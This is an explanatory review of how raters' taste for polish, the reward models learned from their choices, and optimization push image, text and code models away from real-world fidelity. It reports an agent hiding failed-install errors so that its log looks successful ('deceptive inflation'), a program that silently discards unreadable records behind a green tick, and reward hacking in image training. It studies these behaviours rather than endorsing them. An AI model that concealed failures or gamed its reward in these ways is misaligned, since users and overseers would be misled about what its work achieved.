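# Rater preference for polish over real-world fidelity in images, text and code

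## Polish, fidelity and how ratings train a model

Generative models are AI systems that produce images, text or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers tune and rank many of these models using ratings from raters, who compare outputs and pick the better one. A rater may be a person or another model. Raters often pick a cleaner, prettier or more fluent output over one that represents a messy world more accurately. Training on these choices moves a model towards idealized outputs.

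Three invented cases illustrate the problem. A farmer uploads a snapshot and asks an image model for a portrait. One version keeps her sun damage and the scar on her chin, another gives her flawless skin, and her family chooses the second. A laboratory asks a language model to summarize a project in which nine runs failed and two worked. The director prefers the draft that covers only the two that worked, because it reads well and reaches a clear conclusion. A clinic orders a program to import appointment records and, after a demonstration, picks the version that shows a clean screen with a green tick, but that version discards every record it cannot read, without warning.

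### What the raters chose, and what they gave up

The raters in these cases rewarded *polish*, meaning surface qualities that make an output pleasing or easy to take in, such as smooth skin, saturated colour, fluent prose, tidy formatting or neat comments in code. A polished output may or may not be accurate. The raters gave up *fidelity to the world*, which is how accurately an output represents a scene, a fact, a result or a program's actual behaviour.

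Two other properties are easy to confuse with fidelity. *Prompt faithfulness* is how well an output does what the user asked. If the farmer had asked for flawless skin, the flawless portrait would have followed her prompt while still misrepresenting her face. *Realism* is how closely an output resembles real examples of its kind, even if it depicts nothing that exists. A convincing photograph of a farmer who never lived is realistic, but there is no actual face for it to match.

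Fidelity means different things for images, text and code. An image of a real person, place or event should show it as it is. A text should make correct claims and give a fair account overall, so a summary can fail even if every sentence is true (everything the laboratory director read about the two successful runs was true). Code should work on real, untidy inputs, such as a missing field or a date in the wrong format, and should report failure openly when it can't.

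Many generated images show things that don't exist. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Pick-a-Pic* that the main use of image generation is arguably fiction, which no camera could capture. A picture of a dragon asleep in a library has no real scene to match, so only realism and faithfulness to the prompt apply. A complaint that the dragon looks too glossy is about realism, and it matters only if the user wanted something that looks real.

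The best-known measure of realism in images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and ignores the prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues tested nine models on 100 photograph captions, the ranking by FID was nearly the reverse of the ranking by human raters, with a correlation of −0.900. They also noted that raising the guidance scale, a setting that ties an image more tightly to its prompt, worsened FID while people usually found the results more pleasing. FID is a crude measure, so this is weak evidence that people dislike realism, but it does show that developers cannot assume that preference and realism rise together.

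### From choices to scores

Training a model on ratings usually starts with a comparison of two outputs. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one, for a tie or against both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Other projects ask raters to rank several outputs, which yields more comparisons per sitting. For example, ranking four images gives six pairs.

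To turn choices into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)) = σ(rA − rB), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score has meaning only in relation to other scores.

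A *reward model* is a model that developers train on raters' choices to predict which output they would prefer. For images it often goes by the name of human preference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard construction: take an existing language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole to reduce the loss

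loss = −log σ(r of the chosen output − r of the rejected output)

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen output already leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, and training corrects the model much more strongly in the second case. Papers on image reward models write their losses in several ways, but Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argued in *HPSv3* that these share the same underlying objective.

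This loss doesn't record why a rater chose one output over another, so a vote for an accurately drawn hand and a vote for a prettier sunset become the same kind of label. If raters tend to favour gloss, a reward model will predict their votes better by scoring glossier outputs higher than by ignoring gloss, and training will push it to do so.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that the reward model learns from pairs of outputs but then scores each output on its own. Reward models also predict people's choices imperfectly. PickScore, built by Kirstain and colleagues, predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the researchers' friends and colleagues and 56.8% for random guessing.

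A *model judge* is a general language or vision-language model that does a similar job without this special training. The developer prompts it to score or compare outputs. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this as a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which are otherwise very expensive to collect.

Current practice combines human preference ratings with rubric checks. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes over images from more than 100 models. They also had a vision-language model answer yes-or-no checklists on whether each image contained what the prompt requested. These checklists measure faithfulness to the prompt but don't test fidelity to the real world.

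### From scores to a changed model

With an automatic score in hand, the developer can adjust the generative model to raise it. The standard objective has two parts:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The *KL penalty* lowers the reward in proportion to that distance, and β sets how strongly. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves less room to gain reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Because the penalty doesn't measure accuracy, it preserves the starting model's faults along with the rest of its behavior.

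GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common optimization method. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores each one and reinforces those above the group's average. Suppose four portraits of the farmer score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 2, so training makes outputs like the last portrait more likely and outputs like the first less likely. If the portraits differ mainly in how smooth the skin is, the update will reinforce smoothness, even if it contributes little to the overall score.

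Reward models can also shape outputs without reinforcement learning. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists their other uses in image generation: filtering training data, evaluating finished models, and choosing the best of several images before the user sees any.

Optimizing a model for a score can lead to *reward hacking*, where the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure doesn't improve or gets worse. Ban and colleagues saw this when they optimized the image model FLUX.2-dev against preference scores alone. The score kept climbing while the quality of the images levelled off and then fell. They then trained a version on a mix of preference and checklist rewards and audited 205 of its failures. The recurring faults were garbled lettering that the prompt had not requested and cinematic photorealism in place of an illustration style that the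 prompt had named. The second fault shows that photorealism is different from fidelity to the prompt, since those images looked more like photographs but were less faithful to the prompt.

### Leaderboards built from the same choices

Public leaderboards use pairwise votes to rank whole models. Many report Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. After each contest the winner takes points from the loser, and a favourite that wins gains only a little, as *Arena Learning* (2024) describes. In symbols:

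new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In Elo, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected result for A against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) simulated a leaderboard with K at 64 and every starting rating at 1500, so when one newcomer beats another in their first match, their ratings become 1532 and 1468. Chatbot Arena has used both Elo and Bradley–Terry to compute its ratings, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

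The same voters can therefore supply both the training signal and the final evaluation. Ban and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that runs the Arena leaderboards, trained their reward model on Arena votes and then entered the improved FLUX.2-dev on Arena's image leaderboard. Its rating rose from about 1133 to 1202. On the Elo scale, that 69-point lead means winning about 60% of contests. This is good evidence that voters prefer the new images but no evidence about fidelity, because a shared taste for polish would raise both the reward and the rating.

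### What the image raters were told

Five image reward models, including PickScore, recur in research on this subject. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of the same name. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, and Ma and colleagues built its successor, HPSv3. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MPS, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score. The raters for these five models worked from quite different instructions.

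| Reward model | Main source of ratings | Instruction to raters |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | About 584,000 choices by users of a web app | Click the image you personally prefer, or mark a tie |
| ImageReward | About 137,000 pairs from trained annotators | Rank by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| HPSv2 | About 798,000 choices from a team of 57 contractors | Rank by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering prompt match and image quality |
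| MPS | About 918,000 pairs, three annotators for each | Score aesthetics, detail, prompt match and overall quality separately |
| HPSv3 | About 1.17 million comparisons, most with 9 to 19 annotators | Choose the image you prefer, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities |

Some of these instructions favour polish outright. The HPSv2 guidance tells annotators to rank an image with more aesthetic appeal and fidelity above one that matches the prompt better. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", Wu and colleagues rank a cat with elf ears above a blurred, badly malformed image. That ranking is reasonable, but "fidelity" in their guidance means clean rendering. The HPSv3 guidance warns annotators not to consider only how well the image fits the text.

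ImageReward's instructions to annotators come closest to covering fidelity in the sense used here. Xu and colleagues told annotators that an image should be "true to the shape and characteristics of the object", and gave the examples that Spider-Man has two legs and a unicorn one horn. These are conventions about fictional beings, so the annotator is checking an image against common knowledge. The scale also rewards polish. Its top mark requires an image to be free of errors and "beautiful and coordinated", so, read strictly, an accurate picture of something ugly cannot get full marks. The wording of the question affects ratings. Mannering and colleagues found that raters favoured attractive faces more strongly when asked for their aesthetic preference than when asked about fidelity or quality.

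None of the five sets of rater instructions calls for comparing an image with a particular real person, place or event. The HPSv3 data includes real photographs as a standard for high quality, but Ma and colleagues kept only those in the top 10% of each category by a model's aesthetic score. The five reward models also share some of their raters. HPSv3's training mix includes 350,000 pairs from PickScore's dataset and 120,000 from ImageReward's, so agreement between these models is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

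### Three places where polish can enter

A preference for polish can enter training through the raters' choices, the score learned from them, or the optimization, so fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

If raters prefer polish, or their instructions tell them to, even a perfect reward model will reproduce the preference. Rating quickly may contribute to this preference. Ma and colleagues report two sample comparisons in which annotators took about 6 and 10 seconds on average. That is long enough to notice smooth skin, but a rater of text or code working at that pace could not check a source or run a program. Experiments on people can isolate the effect of polish by varying it separately from accuracy.

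The learned score can add its own bias. *AutoRubric-T2I* warns that image models can raise their scores from a reward model by adjusting brightness, contrast and saturation while ignoring the prompt. Ban and colleagues randomly altered these properties during training to make their reward model less sensitive to them. An auditor can test for this bias by having the reward model score two versions of an output that differ only in polish, then comparing the score gap with the gap in human ratings.

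Optimization can turn a small bias in the score into a large change in the outputs, because it searches for whatever scores highest. A reward model may match people's judgments on ordinary outputs and still fail on the unusual ones that this search produces. To detect this failure, researchers have to train against a fixed reward model, vary β or the length of training, and measure fidelity separately from the reward.

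## Theory: how a mild preference for polish becomes a large loss of fidelity

The standard training objective, reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution that shows how far a slight lean in raters' choices can grow. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give it as

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products turns them into probabilities.

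### Amplification

Suppose an image model can answer the farmer's request only with a faithful portrait or an idealized one, and the idealized portrait has a reward 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the idealized portrait 62% of the time, which is a mild preference. Training multiplies the odds of the idealized portrait by exp(0.5/β), so the outcome depends heavily on β and on how often the model idealized before training.

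| Idealized share before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |

If the model starts out producing both options equally often and β is 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this property preference matching. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings.) According to the same paper, a model trained without any regularization would produce only the majority's choice. At β = 0.1 the result is close to that, and an idealized portrait that appeared once in a hundred attempts before training becomes the most common output.

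Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in a language-model run. At that value, with a reward gap of 0.5, the formula would give almost no probability to the faithful portrait, although a run of 600 steps, like theirs, may stop well short of the exact solution.

The reward gap has to come from a preference that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows that independent errors shrink as votes accumulate, while a systematic shift can persist into the reward model and change how likely different outputs are. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in real systems.

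Real models can produce far more than two outputs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of the result. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any measurable trait of an output. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, such as idealized skin,

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

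Here p is the trait's share before training. The terms m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's outputs with and without the trait, and Z is the average over all its outputs. Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p × (1 − p) that a confident starting model will hardly shift. That holds under weak optimization, but when β is low, a 1% share grows to 60% (bottom row of the table).

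The average reward doesn't always predict which kind of image training will favor. Suppose every faithful portrait scores 1, while 90% of idealized portraits look waxy and score 0 and the other 10% are stunning and score 3. The idealized portraits average only 0.3. Starting from an even split, training with β at 2 lowers their share to 45%, but training with β at 0.5 raises it to 85%, because the exponential then gives most of the weight to the few portraits that score 3. A developer who tried only gentle optimization would see fidelity improve and could easily expect stronger optimization to improve it further.

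Choosing the best of several samples has a similar effect without any training. If the idealized portrait always scores higher than the faithful one and the model produces each half the time, the user gets a faithful portrait only when every sample is faithful. That happens 25% of the time with two samples, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because the choice depends only on which sample ranks first.

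Shapira and colleagues also worked out when raters' votes create a reward gap. They pair each output that has the trait with each one that lacks it, convert the share of votes for the output with the trait into log-odds, and average the results. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward is higher for outputs with the trait exactly when this number is positive. Outputs with the trait can therefore win most pairings and still get a lower average reward. For example, if raters prefer the idealized output by 60 to 40 in nine pairings out of ten, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is glaring, the average is about −0.1 and the reward is slightly higher for fidelity. Raters who almost always reject obvious errors can thus offset their own mild preference for polish, at least under weak optimization.

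Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models and found that agreeing with a user's mistake earned a higher reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting from more samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

The theory assumes a fixed reward and a model that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, training can stop early, and the model can lack the capacity to fit the solution, so the percentages above are theoretical limits rather than predictions. The arithmetic also amplifies any preference, including one for fidelity. If the gap of 0.5 favours the faithful portrait, training with β at 0.1 produces that portrait over 99% of the time.

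Rewarding polish can even improve fidelity when the two are correlated in the starting model. Suppose half of a model's answers are polished, and 80% of the polished answers and 20% of the plain ones are accurate. A reward for polish alone that scores polished answers 0.5 higher, with β at 0.1, lifts accuracy from 50% to nearly 80%. Accuracy then stops rising because the reward can't separate accurate polished answers from inaccurate ones. Removing polish from the reward may not help, since optimization can move to another correlated feature, a result that Lamparth and colleagues formalized.

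### Typicality bias

Amplification takes the reward gap as given. One possible source of the gap is *typicality bias*, a rater's preference for familiar, predictable outputs over equally good unusual ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, based this hypothesis on psychological research which suggests that people like what they have met before and take text that is easy to process as more truthful. They wrote the reward as

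reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

The base model is the language model before any tuning on instructions or ratings. Since it has learned from an enormous body of text, its probabilities serve as a rough measure of how typical a piece of writing is. The weight α says how much raters care about typicality once usefulness is fixed. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

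probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

The base model's distribution is now raised to a power above 1, which shifts probability from rare outputs to common ones. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the power is 3. If two equally useful answers start at 60% and 40%, their cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, and rescaling gives about 77% and 23%. The rarest outputs lose the most, so three answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% end at about 78%, 17% and 5%.

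A typical answer can be true. If the 60% answer is correct, sharpening raises accuracy from 60% to 77%, but if it is a popular misconception, the probability of the correct answer falls from 40% to 23%. Sharpening harms fidelity most where the truth is unusual, as with the scar on the farmer's chin or a project in which most runs failed.

The calculation also assumes that raters find the answers equally useful. If raters notice that the less typical answer is right and give it 0.2 more reward for that, its share rises to about 69% in the two-answer example, despite the typicality bias. The bias matters mainly when raters consider the answers equally good, so its effect on fidelity depends on whether they can tell a true answer from a false one.

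To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer, meaning the one with the higher average log-probability per token, was also rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

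The paper also checks four preference datasets against five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict. This is weaker evidence about human raters than the HelpSteer result. Most of the datasets lack separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, so the check didn't hold correctness fixed, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

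The estimates can't go straight into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, whereas the regression used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens each, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of about 0.0057 for the whole output. With β at 0.1, that gives a power of about 1.06, where direct substitution would give 6.7. A power of 1.06 can still matter for long answers. If the total log-probabilities of two answers differ by 10, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.8 in favor of the more typical one. The power of 3 in the example is only an illustration.

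Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways, and improbable text is often bad text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that more random sampling produces incoherence more reliably than novelty, and that the quality of generated text falls when its likelihood is very low or very high. Part of the estimated α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. The second finding also conflicts with the model's simple form, in which more probable text always earns more reward.

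Two papers offer explanations other than typicality bias for *mode collapse*, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few stock responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated on a few responses. Neither explanation requires raters to prefer typical text.

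A model's outputs may narrow even without ratings. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, also narrows outputs, and more so in larger models. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than its target data, and that enough data brings it close to the target. A narrow range of outputs is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that raters favoured typical outputs.

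### Partial observability

Training can damage fidelity even if raters have no preference for polish. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who care only about the true outcome but see only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the full events from the visible evidence, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better on average under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as judgments of what actually happened, so it selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

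The main example is a software agent that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for general computing on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log file. The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and concealing the failure loses a further r points because the user dislikes concealment.

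After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try CUDA openly, or try it with a command suffix that discards error messages. A success appears in the log either way. A concealed failure, however, leaves exactly the same log as stopping after the driver. Let h be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability the rater gives to a concealed failure on seeing such a log. The log then appears to be worth 1 − h(5 + r) points. An open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Concealing a failure looks better than admitting it whenever

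h < 5 / (5 + r)

Take r = 5, which puts the threshold at 0.5, and suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| What the agent does after the driver | True average value | Apparent value, h = 0.2 | Apparent value, h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Tries CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 1 | 5 | 2 |

With a trusting rater (h = 0.2), RLHF selects the agent that hides errors. Its work looks worth 5 points but is worth 1. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the selected behaviour looks better than the best available behaviour and makes the rater overestimate its results by more on average. The definition doesn't require intent. The clinic's import program fits this pattern because it shows the same green tick whether or not it discarded records.

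With a suspicious rater (h = 0.8), trying openly both looks best and is best. But suspicion can also favour the wrong choice. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 20% of the time. Trying openly is then worth −1 on average, so the agent should stop after the driver, for 1 point. To the suspicious rater, however, stopping still looks like a concealed failure, and the rater values it at −7. RLHF therefore selects the agent that tries openly, even though the attempt will probably fail, because the rater can see from its log that it hid nothing. This is *overjustification*, in which the behaviour reduces the rater's underestimation of the agent but lowers the true value of the work.

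In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs a programming library and, to prove that it succeeded, produces a long log that the user would prefer not to see. Overjustification can make an output less pleasant to read as well as less useful, so hidden information doesn't always push a model towards polish.

Lang and colleagues analysed cases where the same events always produce the same evidence and the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. They proved that if RLHF selects behaviour that isn't truly optimal, and wouldn't select the truly optimal behaviour, then the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The argument extends to direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

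The problem disappears if raters see everything relevant. It also disappears if they know exactly how the agent behaves and reason perfectly about probabilities, because they could then work out its average performance without looking at any log. Lang and colleagues call this second case unrealistic.

A more practical idea is to give the learning system information about what raters can see and tend to believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four. The version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited votes. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons between logs can't be used to work out how much the user values each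 case separately.

The simulations confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often real raters are in this position. This is probably common when the work is long or raters judge it in seconds.

### The perception–distortion tradeoff

Realism can also conflict with fidelity, and this conflict doesn't depend on raters or rewards. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) studies image restoration, in which an algorithm tries to recover an original image from a blurred, noisy or shrunken copy. *Distortion* is the average difference between the restored image and the original, so low distortion means high fidelity to the world. The paper defines *perceptual quality* as how closely the statistics of the restored images, taken together, match those of natural images. This measures realism without comparing each restored image with its original.

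This definition corresponds to a guessing game. An ideal observer sees an image that is equally likely to be natural or restored, and guesses which it is. The observer is right 50% of the time if natural and restored images have identical statistics, and always right if the two distributions do not overlap.

A single missing pixel is enough to show the conflict. Suppose that, given the damaged image, its true value is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

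| Restoration method | Average squared error | Ideal observer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Always fill in 0, the average | 1 | 100% |
| Always fill in +1 | 2 | 75% |
| Fill in +1 or −1 at random | 2 | 50% |

Filling in the average, 0, gives the lowest squared error, but the result always looks fake because no real pixel is 0. In a full image, this averaging appears as blur. A random choice looks perfectly real but doubles the error, because it is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

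Always filling in +1 resembles an idealized output. Each restored pixel is plausible by itself, but together the pixels are too uniform. The method is also no more accurate here than a random guess. A method that always picks the most probable original can produce this uniformity. Blau and Michaeli applied such a method to noisy images of handwritten digits mixed with some blank squares, and as the noise grew, more of the restored images came out blank.

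For the general case, they proved that allowing more distortion never worsens the best perceptual quality an algorithm can reach, for any measure of distortion. They also proved that, under a mild condition on how realism is measured, the tradeoff is steepest at its extremes. An algorithm that is already very accurate must give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy, and the reverse holds for one that is already very realistic. When distortion is measured by squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, and the missing pixel example requires exactly twice.

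These results assume that the damaged image doesn't determine the original. The more the damaged image reveals about it, the smaller the conflict between realism and accuracy. Suppose the damaged image includes a clue to the pixel's value that is right 90% of the time. The most accurate guess is 0.8 in the direction of the clue, with an error of 0.36. Copying the clue gives a perfectly realistic pixel with an error of 0.40, so realism now adds about 11% to the error instead of 100%, and it would add nothing if the clue were perfect.

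Realism and fidelity can also improve together when an algorithm is far from the theoretical limit. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images to four times their size and found that the more realistic ones were less accurate near the limit, but that both qualities could improve further away from it. Much of a weak model's progress may therefore involve no tradeoff.

The same reasoning applies to compression, where file size controls how much information survives. In *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, Blau and Michaeli (2019) showed that high perceptual quality generally requires either a larger file or a less accurate reconstruction. According to *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), researchers adopted this statistical definition of quality because many earlier attempts to score an image without its original had limited success, while generative models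 are built to match the distribution of natural images directly.

When a model restores a portrait from a poor snapshot, the tradeoff means that it may produce convincing skin but put a scar in the wrong place. The theorem doesn't apply to an invented scene like the dragon in the library. It also doesn't explain gloss, such as saturated colour and flawless skin, which can make a collection of images less like natural photographs and each image less like its subject. A model that adds gloss may therefore lose both realism and fidelity.

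## Experiments with human raters

Typicality bias and partial observability both depend on claims about how raters behave, which experiments on people can test. Few studies both vary polish separately from quality and compare raters' judgments with an independent measure of accuracy.

### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues studied one preference in raters' choices, in reward models and in the images that optimization produces. They recruited 51 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and kept the data from 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Participants believed that AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100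 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The main test uses only the two photographs in each set. If both are equally good photographs, a consistent preference for the more attractive face points to a bias. Participants tended to rank a photograph higher if they found the face more attractive, with a p-value of 0.0018 under the fidelity instruction and 0.0006 under the aesthetic one. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if attractiveness had no connection with ranking. These figures make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the bias.

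Faces that participants found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiar faces did not rank significantly higher. This does not support typicality bias, although a face can be typical without seeming familiar.

No participant could compare a face with the person it showed, so "fidelity" here could only mean realism or technical quality. The experiment doesn't test whether people prefer a flattering portrait of somebody they know to an accurate one, as the farmer's family did.

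Mannering and colleagues also simulated a leaderboard from the participants' rankings. They matched real faces against generated ones, chose the faces based on how much they differed in attractiveness, and averaged the final Elo ratings over 10,000 runs.

| Match-up | Mean attractiveness (real, generated) | Final Elo (real, generated) |
|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones | 34.1, 67.9 | 1438, 1562 |
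| More attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones | 63.5, 53.7 | 1506, 1494 |

The attractive generated faces lead by about 124 Elo points, which means they win about two contests in three. The attractive real faces lead by only 12, but their advantage in attractiveness was also much smaller. A straight line through the two results would put generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. Two results are too few to show that the relationship is linear, but they give no sign that raters favored faces for being real.

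Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as showing what could happen, since no leaderboard selects its images this way. Another weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to call it attractive. This could inflate both the main result and the simulated lead.

The reward models showed a similar pattern. Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity photographs and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as youth, hair colour and attractiveness, which gave 16,000 images. They correlated the strength of each edit with the reward. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with reward for four of the five models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2), 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30.

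CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, did not favour attractive faces in this way. Many of the reward models were built from CLIP, so their preference probably came from training on human choices. Editing a photograph may change more than the intended attribute, so Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five models trained partly on real images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections.

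One pair of images shows that attractiveness can outweigh visible faults. Stable Diffusion v1.5 (2022) produced an attractive face with misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin. GPT-Image-2 (2026) produced an unattractive version of the face with no obvious faults. All four reward models scored the Stable Diffusion image higher.

Optimizing for these scores can produce images that contradict the prompt. Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to adjust the random noise from which each image starts. A separate model estimated attractiveness from 0 to 1. After 20 steps, average attractiveness had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The HPSv2.1 score for the PixArt-α images also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, even though they no longer matched the prompt.

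Other traits changed along with attractiveness. In a smaller run of 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 changed the other way, according to an automatic classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. These figures depend on imperfect tools. The attractiveness model, for example, agreed with human yes-or-no labels 81% of the time.

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores:

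adjusted score = original score + a × attractiveness + b

They chose a and b to keep the scores close to the originals while minimizing the *mutual information* between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion v3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

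Before the correction can be used, someone must identify the bias and build a way to measure it. The correction also treats every link between attractiveness and score as bias, although a badly drawn face can be unattractive and also deserve a lower score. Mannering and colleagues tested the correction on finished images but did not train a generator with it, so their results don't show whether optimization would shift to another feature, such as smooth skin.

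The evidence from people is narrower than the evidence from reward models. It comes from 47 raters and photographs of celebrities, and it assumes that the photographs are equal in quality. The dataset's labels give this assumption some support, since they mark none of the photographs as blurry. Mannering and colleagues also ran an AI-image detector, which on average scored the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of 100 sets. This result supports the claim that photographs are more realistic than generated faces, but not the assumption of equal quality among the photographs.

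### Faces judged more real than photographs

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes experiments in which people judged generated faces to be more realistic than real ones. Miller and colleagues named this effect *AI hyperrealism*. They attribute it to generated faces looking more average and more familiar, qualities that people mistake for signs of a real person.

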